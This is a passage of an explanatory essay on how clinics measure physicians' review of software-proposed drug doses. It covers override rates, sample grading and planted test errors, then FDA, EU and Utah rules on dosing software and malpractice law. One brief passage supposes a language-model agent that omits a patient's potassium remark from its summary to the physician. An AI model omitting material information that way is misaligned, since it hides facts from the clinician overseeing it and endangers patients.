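A clinic that wants to know whether its physicians are checking the software's doses will probably look first at how often they refuse one, which the records system can count automatically. The physician in the spironolactone case signed all forty proposals in her batch, so her override rate for that batch was zero. It would also have been zero if all forty doses had been right and she had read every chart.

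### What counts as an override

The override rate is a simple fraction:

override rate = alerts or proposals the clinician did not follow ÷ alerts or proposals the clinician saw

A clinician overrides an alert by leaving her order unchanged, but she overrides a dose proposal by changing or rejecting the dose. When she is in a hurry, she tends to dismiss alerts and sign proposals because that lets her carry on. The same inattention therefore produces a high override rate for alerts and a low one for proposals.

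Careful prescribers can override most alerts and still accept nearly all of the software's proposed doses. A prescriber who makes no mistakes will override 95% of alerts if one in 20 points to a real problem, and 2% of proposed doses if 98% of them are right.

Researchers also count overrides differently. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians cancelled an order after an alert and then entered it again. It counts an identical order within 48 hours as an override, which the same researchers' earlier work did not. Dose proposals raise a similar problem. If a program calculates 1,190 mg of vancomycin and the physician writes 1,250 mg because that is easier to prepare, the clinic has to decide whether that counts as an override.

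Override rates also depend on screen design. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one hospital, mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 0.99%. The mandatory alerts presumably covered more serious problems, but they were also harder to ignore.

### Why clinicians override most drug alerts

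Studies published by 2006 put the override rate for drug safety alerts between 49% and 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%.

A rate that high usually means the software warns too often. A typical alert appears whenever two facts occur together, such as an order for potassium chloride and poor kidney function. The rule behind it may not account for the patient being in intensive care, short of potassium and having a blood test every few hours. Some alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert for patients being admitted to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. A high override rate is a good way to find alerts like this.

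Hospitals worry that too many irrelevant warnings cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians start to dismiss important alerts as well. The idea is plausible, but researchers have rarely measured it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue.

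Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue would be a more convincing explanation if clinicians overrode every kind of alert at a similar rate. The rates often differ. In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues include, prescribers overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, which indicates that they had not stopped reading the alerts.

### Kidney-dosing alerts

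Most of the evidence closest to dosing software concerns alerts that a drug or dose is wrong for a patient's kidneys. Cho, Slight and colleagues studied how prescribers responded to 4,120 of these alerts in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014). Prescribers ignored 78.2% of them, according to *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* (Sonoda, 2025), a review of kidney-dosing software. Reviewers then examined 289 of the ignored alerts and judged that the prescriber had been right to ignore only 29.4%. If those 289 were typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed more than half of all the alerts.

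Nanji and colleagues studied outpatient alerts over the same three years. They also found that prescribers overrode 78% of kidney alerts, but the researchers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate, according to Poly and colleagues. The two research teams shared members, so the gap between 29.4% and 12% suggests how much the result depends on which overrides the graders pick and what they accept as a good reason.

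Intensive-care data from a Boston hospital show how misleading a change in the override rate can be. When the hospital replaced its home-grown alert system with a commercial one, it got much higher rates of both alerts and overrides, as Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, describe. For kidney alerts, Poly and colleagues' tables give these figures:

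| | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 74.4% | 27.0% | 54% |
| New system | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12% |

The override rate rose, while the share of alerts that prescribers wrongly dismissed fell by more than three quarters. This probably had little to do with better prescribing. About half of the overrides graded under the new system were of warnings about electrolytes such as potassium, which the old system had not given. Intensive-care staff measure electrolytes constantly. The hospital's total number of alerts also rose about fivefold. If kidney alerts rose by the same factor, then for every 100 alerts with 54 wrong overrides under the old system, there were 500 with about 61 under the new one. The number of mistakes may therefore hardly have changed, though this estimate is rough because the graders checked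 only selected alerts.

Alerts can also be useful even if physicians override most of them. Sonoda describes a hospital system by Chertow and colleagues that suggested doses based on kidney function. Only 15% of its 97,151 alerts led to a change in the order, yet the share of appropriate doses rose from 54% to 67%. *The effect of a Clinical Decision Support System on the frequency* reports a similar measure for cancer drugs. After a hospital introduced patient-specific alerts, physicians adjusted the dose according to guidelines in 34% of cases, up from 21%. The gain came from patients with liver problems. The rate did not change significantly for patients with kidney problems, whose physicians had already been receiving a general alert. Both results are more informative than an override rate because they describe the doses patients were prescribed.

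### Interaction alerts

Interaction alerts warn that two drugs may be dangerous together, but the physician often already knows about the risk and has decided to accept it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a pooled override rate of 79.8%. The share of overrides that graders considered wrong ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, so an average would mean very little.

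A high override rate is also weak evidence against an individual physician. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers had already screened out many unimportant warnings there. They picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and graded eight overrides from each. Even in this group, 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers including sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart.

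### Harm after a wrong override

Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for injuries, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. In one of these studies, which followed patients in six intensive care units, reviewers found possible or definite drug injuries after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. Most of these injuries were only possibly due to the drug, and many were electrocardiogram changes.

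Serious harm was rare in an earlier study of intensive-care patients. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the US government's patient safety website, reports that a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts identified 7 adverse drug events. These events were more likely when the clinician had overridden the alert in error. Wong and colleagues found no injuries after 43 overrides of alerts about drug pairs that patients should never take together, but with so few cases the true injury rate could still be about 7%.

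These studies support grading overrides, because the grade predicted harm. They give much less support for reducing the override rate for its own sake, since most overrides were justified.

### Showing fewer alerts, or forcing physicians to obey them

A hospital can reduce overrides by removing unnecessary alerts. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested this approach in nine Dutch intensive care units with 9,887 patients. Each unit switched at a randomly chosen time to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers found that staff gave 12% fewer of those combinations.

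This is good evidence for well-chosen alerts, but it is less clear that removing the useless ones caused the improvement. Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four had none, so some of the improvement could have come from adding a few relevant alerts.

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, including Bakker's. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them, but less often in randomised trials (8 of 13), which are the stronger design, than in other studies (50 of 56). Only about ten studies reported what happened to patients. Seven of those found a benefit, including the Dutch trial, in which intensive-care stays became shorter.

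A hospital can also make an alert nearly impossible to override, which keeps the override rate low even if the alert harms patients. Bell and colleagues describe a randomised trial of such an alert, which appeared when physicians ordered a particular antibiotic for patients on warfarin. The researchers stopped the trial early because some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others came off warfarin by mistake.

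### How often clinicians accept a proposed dose

Physicians seem to accept proposed doses far more readily than they follow alerts. Sonoda describes a system by Hirsch and colleagues that filled in the dose, frequency and duration according to kidney function as soon as the prescriber chose a drug. Prescribers accepted 42,670 of 44,267 of these orders, or 96%. Physicians ignored 78.2% of Cho's alerts, which also gave advice about kidneys. The comparison is loose because the hospitals and drugs differed, but much of the gap is probably because accepting a completed order saves work, while obeying an alert adds work.

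Physicians in the Chinese hospital trial adopted 98.9% of the algorithm's insulin doses. In intensive care, however, clinicians overrode maximum-dose alerts more often for insulin than for any other drug, and almost 90% of the overrides for all drugs were appropriate, according to PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*.

In the 1998 warfarin trial, staff corrected the computer often at first and hardly ever later, a change that a single override rate would hide. Clinicians may disagree with the software more often about antibiotics that need blood tests, such as vancomycin. In the 1990 aminoglycoside trial, investigators excluded nearly a third of the computer arm because of such disagreement.

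Like the agreement rates from Utah's prescribing pilot, these acceptance rates leave open whether the physician or the software was right.

### An override rate of 5.7%

Suppose software proposes 1,000 doses and 20 of them are wrong. A physician reviews them all, catches 8 of the wrong doses and needlessly changes 49 of the 980 right ones. Her override rate is 5.7%. Only 14% of her overrides helped, and she signed 12 wrong doses, though the rate alone could suggest healthy scepticism.

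Two reviewers could have the same override rate even if one is much better at recognising errors and the other changes 57 proposals at random without reading them.

| Reviewer | Wrong doses caught | Right doses changed | Wrong doses signed | Overrides that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician above | 8 | 49 | 12 | 14% |
| A better reviewer | 18 | 39 | 2 | 32% |
| Random changes | about 1 | about 56 | about 19 | 2% |

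The reason is visible in the formula for the rate. If *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones the physician catches and *n* the share of right ones she needlessly changes, then:

override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *n*

For the first physician, this is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.057. A clinic knows only the total, and many combinations of *p*, *c* and *n* produce the same total. When errors are rare, *c* hardly affects it. If one proposal in 500 is wrong, catching every error instead of none raises the override rate by 0.2 percentage points.

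The first physician's review still does some good, because it reduces the number of wrong doses from 20 to 12. But if about one in six of her needless changes did as much harm as a wrong proposal, the review would have no net benefit.

A hospital would be making a mistake by setting physicians a target override rate. A physician required to override at least 5% of proposals can meet the target by making small, pointless changes, and one whose manager praises high acceptance will approve more proposals.

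### Grading a sample of decisions

Hospitals can have independent clinicians judge whether each override was appropriate. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or physicians did this using criteria agreed in advance. Their agreement was high, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). However, graders who apply the same lenient criteria will also agree with each other. Many prescribers gave "will monitor" as their reason for an override, and graders could count that as appropriate. For spironolactone, a grader should also check whether anyone ordered the potassium test.

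Grading only the overrides would show that 49 of the 57 were needless, but it would miss the 12 wrong doses among the 943 proposals the physician accepted, which are the worst problem in the example. The clinic also has to grade a random sample of the accepted proposals. A sample of 200 would contain two or three of the wrong doses on average, with about a 6% chance of containing none.

The clinic could keep graders from favouring either side by showing them the chart with both doses and not revealing which came from the software. It should also obtain records from other clinics for the sampled patients. A grader with only the chart from the spironolactone case might well approve 50 mg, because she wouldn't see the potassium of 5.7 either.

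### Planting wrong doses on purpose

A clinic most needs to know *c*, the share of dangerous proposals that its physicians stop. It can measure *c* directly by planting test errors and blocking them before they reach a pharmacy. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags.

One test a week would give each physician about 50 a year. If a physician caught 20, her estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. That interval is too wide for comparing colleagues, but pooling ten physicians' results would provide 500 tests and reduce the margin for the group's rate to about 4 percentage points either way.

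The tests would have practical problems. If a block failed, a patient could receive a deliberately wrong dose, which would be very hard to defend. The clinic could reduce the risk by having a separate program do the blocking and by planting only errors that a pharmacist would also recognise, though this would exclude subtle errors. Physicians may learn to spot invented patients, but if the clinic uses real charts, a conscientious physician might telephone a patient about a dose that nobody meant to prescribe. Telling the physician about the test as soon as she rejects or questions the dose would prevent most such calls.

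Missing information is harder to simulate realistically. A tester can easily type 500 mg in place of 50 mg, but a physician's response to that error is little evidence of whether she would ask for a newer potassium result. Testing that would require putting a recent result where a careful physician would look and leaving it out of the software's summary. Tests also make errors more common. If one proposal in 500 is dangerous, a physician who signs forty a day would see more planted errors than real ones, and she may become more alert than usual. This is good for patients, but it means the result applies only while the tests continue.

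The ethical objection to these tests is that the clinic deceives its staff and takes their attention away from patients. A clinic can answer much of this objection by telling physicians in advance that tests will occur, without saying when. Each test takes only 90 seconds. Physicians may also fear that a manager will discipline them for missing a test. It would help to report results for the clinic as a whole and share individual results only with the physician concerned, although a clinic may not be able to promise that the records will stay private in a lawsuit.

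The case for testing is strongest for drugs like spironolactone, for which a missed error can be fatal. A clinic also takes a risk, without these patients' knowledge, if it relies on physicians' signatures to protect them but doesn't measure how many errors the physicians catch. For an acne cream, grading a sample would be enough.

### Review time

Software can record how long a physician spends on each proposal. If she signs forty in two minutes, she averages three seconds each and cannot have read every potassium result and its date. A long time is weaker evidence that she did read them, because the screen may stay open while she answers the phone. A record of whether she opened the laboratory results before signing would be more useful than the time alone.

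A quick response isn't always careless. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, clinicians took a median of 7 seconds to acknowledge an alert about treating sinusitis, yet the share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Seven seconds was enough for a simple message about a familiar illness, but it would not be enough to review a heart failure patient's drugs and kidney function.

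### Harm per dose change

Patients care most about whether a dose change hurts them. A clinic could measure this by counting the injuries caused by doses and dividing by the number of dose changes, including those that physicians altered. The count should include harm from doses that were too low or came too late. Otherwise, a physician could achieve a perfect record by refusing every increase.

The cause of an injury is often uncertain, as in the spironolactone case, and an injured patient may go to another hospital that never informs the clinic. Serious injuries are also rare. Researchers would need about 23,500 dose changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 2 injuries per 1,000 changes to 1. A clinic with 1,000 patients, each with a proposed dose change every two weeks, would take nearly two years to collect enough for both groups.

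Blood tests would give an earlier answer. A clinic could count how many patients have a potassium above 5.5 within two weeks of a spironolactone increase, as long as it also reports how many were not tested. Otherwise, it could improve its figures by testing fewer people.

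## When regulators treat dosing software as a medical device

A clinic that counts injuries learns about a faulty program only after patients have taken the doses. Regulators can look for faults before a company sells the software, but only if the law treats it as a medical device. In the United States, a program is exempt from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it lets the physician check the basis of its advice and meets three other conditions.

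### The four conditions for an exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. The guidance isn't binding, but it tells developers which products the FDA intends to pursue. A program escapes device regulation only if it meets all four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns of readings from sensors.
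2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Much insulin software fails the first condition for exemption because it analyses repeated readings from a continuous glucose sensor. These readings form a pattern, so the software is a device. The FDA treats a single laboratory result, such as a potassium of 4.0 mmol/L in one of its examples, as ordinary medical information. A vancomycin program that uses two or three blood levels is harder to classify, because the FDA counts a day's series of troponin tests, which measure heart damage, as a pattern but exempts software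 that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry.

Under the third condition, software that advises patients is always a device. A program that shows a physician the insulin table from Singapore General Hospital could be exempt, but an app that used the same table to tell a patient what to inject would be a device.

The program in the spironolactone case used one potassium result and the drug's label to advise a physician. It easily meets the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet because the program proposed one specific dose.

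### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a program that offered only one recommendation failed the third condition. On 6 January 2026 the agency announced it would not enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* points out that the software is still technically a regulated product. The FDA could therefore resume enforcement without a new law.

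The FDA also removed urgency from the third condition, which a National Law Review article lists among the heaviest edits. The removal had a limited effect because software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth condition. A corrected version, dated 29 January, deleted leftover references to urgency. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the update incremental.

Some critics doubted that the FDA had good grounds for its concern about automation bias. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) asked what evidence the agency had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm. The question was fair, as the FDA's 2026 guidance still cites only one source for its account of automation bias, a 2004 aeronautics conference paper on time-critical systems. The agency could have made a stronger case with medical experiments such as Lyell's,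 in which faulty prescribing alerts misled medical students.

It is unclear whether the new policy covers software that proposes a single dose. For the heart failure patient on 25 mg of spironolactone, increasing to 50 mg and staying on 25 mg were both reasonable on the information available. On a strict reading, a program that shows only "50 mg" therefore falls outside the policy. The FDA's examples suggest a broader reading. One is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic, although physicians can often choose among several. None of the examples involves a routine dose increase for a physician to sign.

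A cautious developer could list both doses with 50 mg first, since the FDA accepts a prioritised list of options. That small change might satisfy the third condition, but it would give the physician no new information about the patient's potassium.

### Whether a physician can check the basis of a dose

To satisfy the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that a developer identify the program's users, patients and inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The program should also alert the physician to missing or unusual data. In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, Evans and Ossorio (2018) asked whether such software can provide explanations a doctor can understand, which depends on how the software works.

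A printed titration rule is the easiest kind to check, because the physician can see the potassium of 4.6, the limit of 5.0 and the next step on the label. In one FDA example, about patients with lung disease, the program also shows the date of each measurement. In another, the program reports when an expected record is missing. The spironolactone program could likewise display "potassium 4.6, five weeks old, no newer result found". It would then very likely meet the fourth condition, even though it would still propose 50 mg.

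The FDA accepts statistical models, so a pharmacokinetic program can also qualify as non-device software. The physician doesn't have to repeat the Bayesian calculation, but she needs to see the date of the kidney test and some indication of how much the patient's own blood level changed the estimate. A vancomycin program that showed only a dose and a predicted exposure probably wouldn't qualify.

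A dosing policy learned from patient records has no table or short equation that a physician could read. The FDA does not exclude machine learning, but one of its examples of software that fails the fourth condition is an algorithm trained on 100,000 mammography cases. In that example, the physician cannot tell what information the program took from the patient's record, which variables mattered most, or whether the developer tested it on separate data.

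The developer of an insulin policy could supply all of this. However, explanations had no extra effect on doctors' doses in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, so they can help a program qualify for the exemption without helping physicians much. Disclosing how the policy weighs low blood sugar against high might be more useful, but the FDA does not specifically request it.

A language-model agent that discusses doses with patients is a medical device, regardless of what it shows the physician. If it only prepares proposals for the physician, the FDA expects it to use "inputs that do not omit material information". An agent that leaves a patient's remark about her potassium out of its summary fails this test, and the physician cannot detect the omission from the summary alone. The physician could read every conversation in full, but that might take all morning with forty patients.

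### A signature given in seconds

Under the law, whether dosing software is a medical device depends on what its developer intends it to enable, so the FDA examines the product and its labelling rather than a particular physician's habits. A physician who signs forty proposals in two minutes has not reviewed the basis of each one, but that does not turn the software into a device.

A full queue probably doesn't make the decision "time-critical" either. The FDA's examples of time-critical software mostly involve medical emergencies such as strokes. A spironolactone increase can wait until tomorrow. The physician is hurrying because of how the clinic has scheduled her day.

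Judging the product and not the clinic makes sense, because otherwise the same program could be exempt in a quiet practice and regulated in a busy one. But the exemption assumes that a physician will review the program's advice, and nobody has to show that she does. The FDA doesn't examine an exempt program before it goes on sale, relying instead on the judgement of a physician who may have 15 seconds per patient.

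The FDA could address part of this without new legislation. It already notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the fourth condition. Those tests could give physicians ten minutes to review forty proposed doses, a few of them based on out-of-date results. If most physicians missed the old results, the developer could hardly claim that the screen enables an independent review. The FDA could also consider a developer's advertising. A company that promises physicians they can sign forty doses in two minutes presumably expects them to rely on the software.

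### What clearance requires of insulin software

Most dosing software that the FDA treats as a device reaches the market through the 510(k) route, as MODI did. The new device must have the same intended use as the older device it is compared with, called the predicate. If the technology differs, the developer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. The FDA usually reviews test results and software documentation, and often does not require a clinical trial. After clearance, the company must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused.

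Updoc, one of the companies in ARPA-H's heart programme, has taken this route with an insulin app. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025, and the company announced the clearance six months later, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). The regulatory summary hosted by Innolitics (2025) lists Hygieia's d-Nav as the predicate, the existing device to which the app was compared.

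The app is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the FDA's decision summary, a clinician sets each patient's monitoring and titration instructions, and the app helps the patient follow them. The app's language model only handles conversation with the patient. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes, so the same inputs always produce the same result.

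This design probably made clearance easier, because the FDA could compare the dosing part with older calculators and did not have to decide whether a language model can choose a dose. The conversation can still cause mistakes. If the language model records a glucose reading of 115 as 150, the algorithm will calculate a dose for the wrong reading.

Clearance applies to a particular use, so Updoc's clearance for insulin does not cover its work on heart drugs for ARPA-H. Clearance is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can choose a predicate (the existing device it compares its own with) that was itself cleared by comparison with an older device. The product that researchers originally tested in patients may be several comparisons back.

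Makers of hospital software that adjusts insulin drips will find it hard to avoid device regulation, because the dosing decisions are urgent and the software analyses a series of glucose readings. The FDA granted 510(k) clearance to Glooko's EndoTool IV Cloud in May 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Grants 510(k) Clearance for Glooko's EndoTool IV Cloud Insulin Dosing Platform*).

### Planned software updates

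A company normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or that gives it a substantially different use. Welldoc obtained separate clearances as it added functions to its diabetes app, BlueStar. One covered adjustments to long-acting insulin, and another, in September 2021, covered mealtime and premixed insulin. A later one let the app calculate doses from glucose-sensor data, according to The Hospitalist.

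Repeated submissions are poorly suited to algorithms that developers retrain on new data. Since the end of 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the developer describes each intended change, the tests a new version must pass, and the risks. A plan for an insulin algorithm might permit yearly retraining, provided that the new version causes no more low glucose readings than the old one on a fixed set of test cases. If the new version passes, the developer can release it without another submission. Adding a second drug would fall outside that plan.

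An authorised update can still cause trouble for the physician. She may have learned over several months that the old version dosed thin, elderly patients too aggressively, and the new version may err with different patients. The developer should tell her what has changed, and the clinic should closely review the first few hundred doses after the update.

Exempt software does not need an FDA plan. Its developer could raise the potassium limit from 5.0 to 5.5 overnight, and the physician might not find out unless the clinic's contract required notice.

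### Whether software may prescribe at all

A physician who signs each dose has authorised it as a licensed prescriber, even if she looked at it only briefly. The legal dispute is about prescriptions that no person decides on, which Utah's pilots are meant to allow in their later phases.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026, Gerke, Cohen and Parikh objected that the program in the Doctronic pilot is probably a medical device, and that federal law may not let software prescribe even if Utah does. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, also concluded that the program meets the FDA's definition of a device. The case for this is strong, because the FDA counts even software that only advises patients as a device, and Doctronic's program is designed to issue the renewal itself. Nolla's acne app also analyses photographs of the patient's face, so it fails the first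 condition for an exemption too.

The second objection depends on the wording of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Dispensing a prescription drug without a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" is an offence called misbranding, according to a journal article passage reproduced in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Gerke reads this as requiring a licensed human. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, treats the question as unsettled and suggests Congress or the courts may have to answer it.

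Utah has not licensed software, though its supporters could argue that a state may choose to, since states license physicians and "licensed by law" therefore means licensed by a state. Utah has only agreed not to enforce some of its own conduct rules against the companies and certain clinicians. Holland & Knight notes that these promises cover state administrative enforcement and that federal law still applies. Because the federal provision concerns dispensing, it could also expose pharmacists, who had no part in negotiating the agreements.

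As long as a physician approves each renewal before it goes out, Doctronic can reasonably say that a licensed practitioner has authorised it. That claim would be much harder to make if the clinician named on the prescription had not approved the renewal.

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to the Associated Press report carried by KSL. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, quotes a description of the system as one that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". That description supports the executives' position, but it also supports treating the software as a device, because device law covers products intended to make treatment decisions.

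*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in January 2026 the FDA declined to comment on Utah's pilot and told Politico that the matter was outside its purview. That position is hard to reconcile with the agency's guidance on software for patients. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or might act later. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, said the state would handle what was within its own authority and leave the rest to the FDA. A company that expands on this basis is taking a risk, since the FDA has not promised to leave it alone.

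Some legal commentary is less hostile. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, thinks the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than outright dismissal. She points out that only licensed prescribers can renew prescriptions, that they often do so unpaid, and that many prescriptions for chronic illness change little over time. The stability of these prescriptions supports automated renewals better than automated titration. Gerke said it would be dangerous to include drugs that need individualised doses, and spironolactone, which was on Doctronic's signed list, is one of them.

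MODI and Updoc's insulin app largely avoid this dispute. A clinician prescribes the treatment and the software, and the FDA has cleared the software to guide the doses. Companies that want to titrate heart drugs could do the same, but they would need evidence for each new use.

### The Healthy Technology Act and state laws

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill sponsored by Representative David Schweikert, would amend federal law to let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it. Doctronic would therefore need authorisation from both the state and the FDA. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to Bressman.

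The bill's existence suggests that current law does not allow AI to prescribe, although Congress sometimes passes bills just to clarify existing law. An article on Schweikert's own website, *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* (2025), quotes researchers who doubt that health records are complete or reliable enough to train such a system.

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) suggests licensing AI much as states license clinicians. Bressman's later article describes common standards for entry, tests of competence and continued monitoring. Licensing makes sense for a general system that diagnoses, prescribes and counsels, because no fixed set of tests can cover everything it might do. Software that adjusts the dose of one drug has a narrower task, and the FDA can test it much as it tests other devices.

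About 40 states have passed laws on how clinicians may use AI in care, Holland & Knight reports. Some keep a clinician involved. A 2025 Texas law, for example, requires practitioners to review the records AI creates when they use it to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, though a quick glance might be enough to comply. Utah's 2024 law instead lets officials waive state requirements for selected companies. Doctronic's founders have also talked with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

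### European rules on devices and human oversight

European Union law has no equivalent of the fourth US condition. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that a developer intends for treatment decisions about individual patients is generally a device, even if a physician can check every step. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Snitem* that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA exempts many such alerts.

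The regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The software belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A spironolactone program could plausibly fall in class III, though its developer might argue that routine blood tests make death unlikely. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or higher before it goes on sale.

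The EU's AI Act classes AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk and adds duties for it. A simple table of rules written by people probably does not count as AI under the Act, so only the device rules would apply. For a learned policy, Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard or reverse that output. The developer must also help them stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

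The United States may exempt a program from device regulation if physicians can check it, while the EU requires developers of high-risk AI to let physicians check their software and also to submit it for outside assessment. The European approach protects patients better when physicians are rushed, because someone outside the company has examined the software. It also costs more, which may delay useful programs or keep them out of small clinics.

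The AI Act does not set a minimum review time or specify what share of dangerous doses a physician must catch. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since planted errors still misled the trained physicians in the Pakistan trial. The Act's requirement of "support" could help more if regulators interpret it to include enough time for each review.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. A hospital that installs a learned dosing policy in 2027 will therefore have no duty under Article 26 to provide trained reviewers until August 2028.

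## Malpractice claims against the physician and the hospital

If the spironolactone patient sues in the United States, a court will judge the claim against the physician under state malpractice law, whether or not the software counts as a medical device. AI has rarely appeared in court decisions, so Michelle Mello and Neel Guha looked for guidance in more than 800 lawsuits involving AI or conventional software, inside and outside health care, according to Stanford Medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, citing an opinion article, reports that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. For now, lawyers mostly have to predict how judges will apply older rules to the new software.

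### Duty, breach, causation and damage

The patient has to prove that each of four things is more likely than not. The first is that the physician owed the patient a duty of care. A physician owes this duty to anyone she treats, and raising the dose of a drug is treatment. She would probably owe it even to a patient she had never met, if she received the software's proposed dose change while covering for a colleague.

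The second is breach, which means her care fell below the standard of care. Each side hires medical experts to tell the jury what that standard required. In some states the test is what physicians customarily do, and in others it is what a reasonable physician would do. If most physicians would raise spironolactone based on a five-week-old potassium result, the first test protects her. Under the second, a jury could still decide that the usual practice is careless.

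Causation, the third element, is the hardest to prove in this case because the patient's potassium had already reached 5.7 on the old dose. The physician's lawyer will argue that the patient would have been hospitalized anyway. But a careful physician who learned of that result would have reduced the 25 mg daily dose or stopped the drug, and probably repeated the test. The jury should therefore compare what happened on 50 mg with what would have happened on a reduced dose or none, and that comparison helps the patient's case.

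In a hypothetical case, experts agree that 30 in 100 such patients would have needed a hospital bed even if the physician had stopped the drug, and that 50 in 100 would need one on 50 mg. The higher dose accounts for 20 of the 50 admissions, so the chance that it caused this one is 40%, and the patient loses. If 70 in 100 would instead need a bed on 50 mg, the chance rises to 57% and the patient wins. Some states soften this rule by letting patients recover part of their losses when carelessness reduced their chance of a better outcome.

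The last element is damage, which here includes the hospital bill, any lost wages, and the pain and fear of the illness. A patient who took the same 50 mg tablets and was not harmed would have no claim, even though the physician was equally careless. Malpractice lawsuits are also expensive to bring, so most cases of poor dose review will never reach a court.

The physician may not be the only clinician sued. Another clinic knew that a patient on spironolactone had a potassium of 5.7, and if it told nobody, it may have a weaker defense than the physician.

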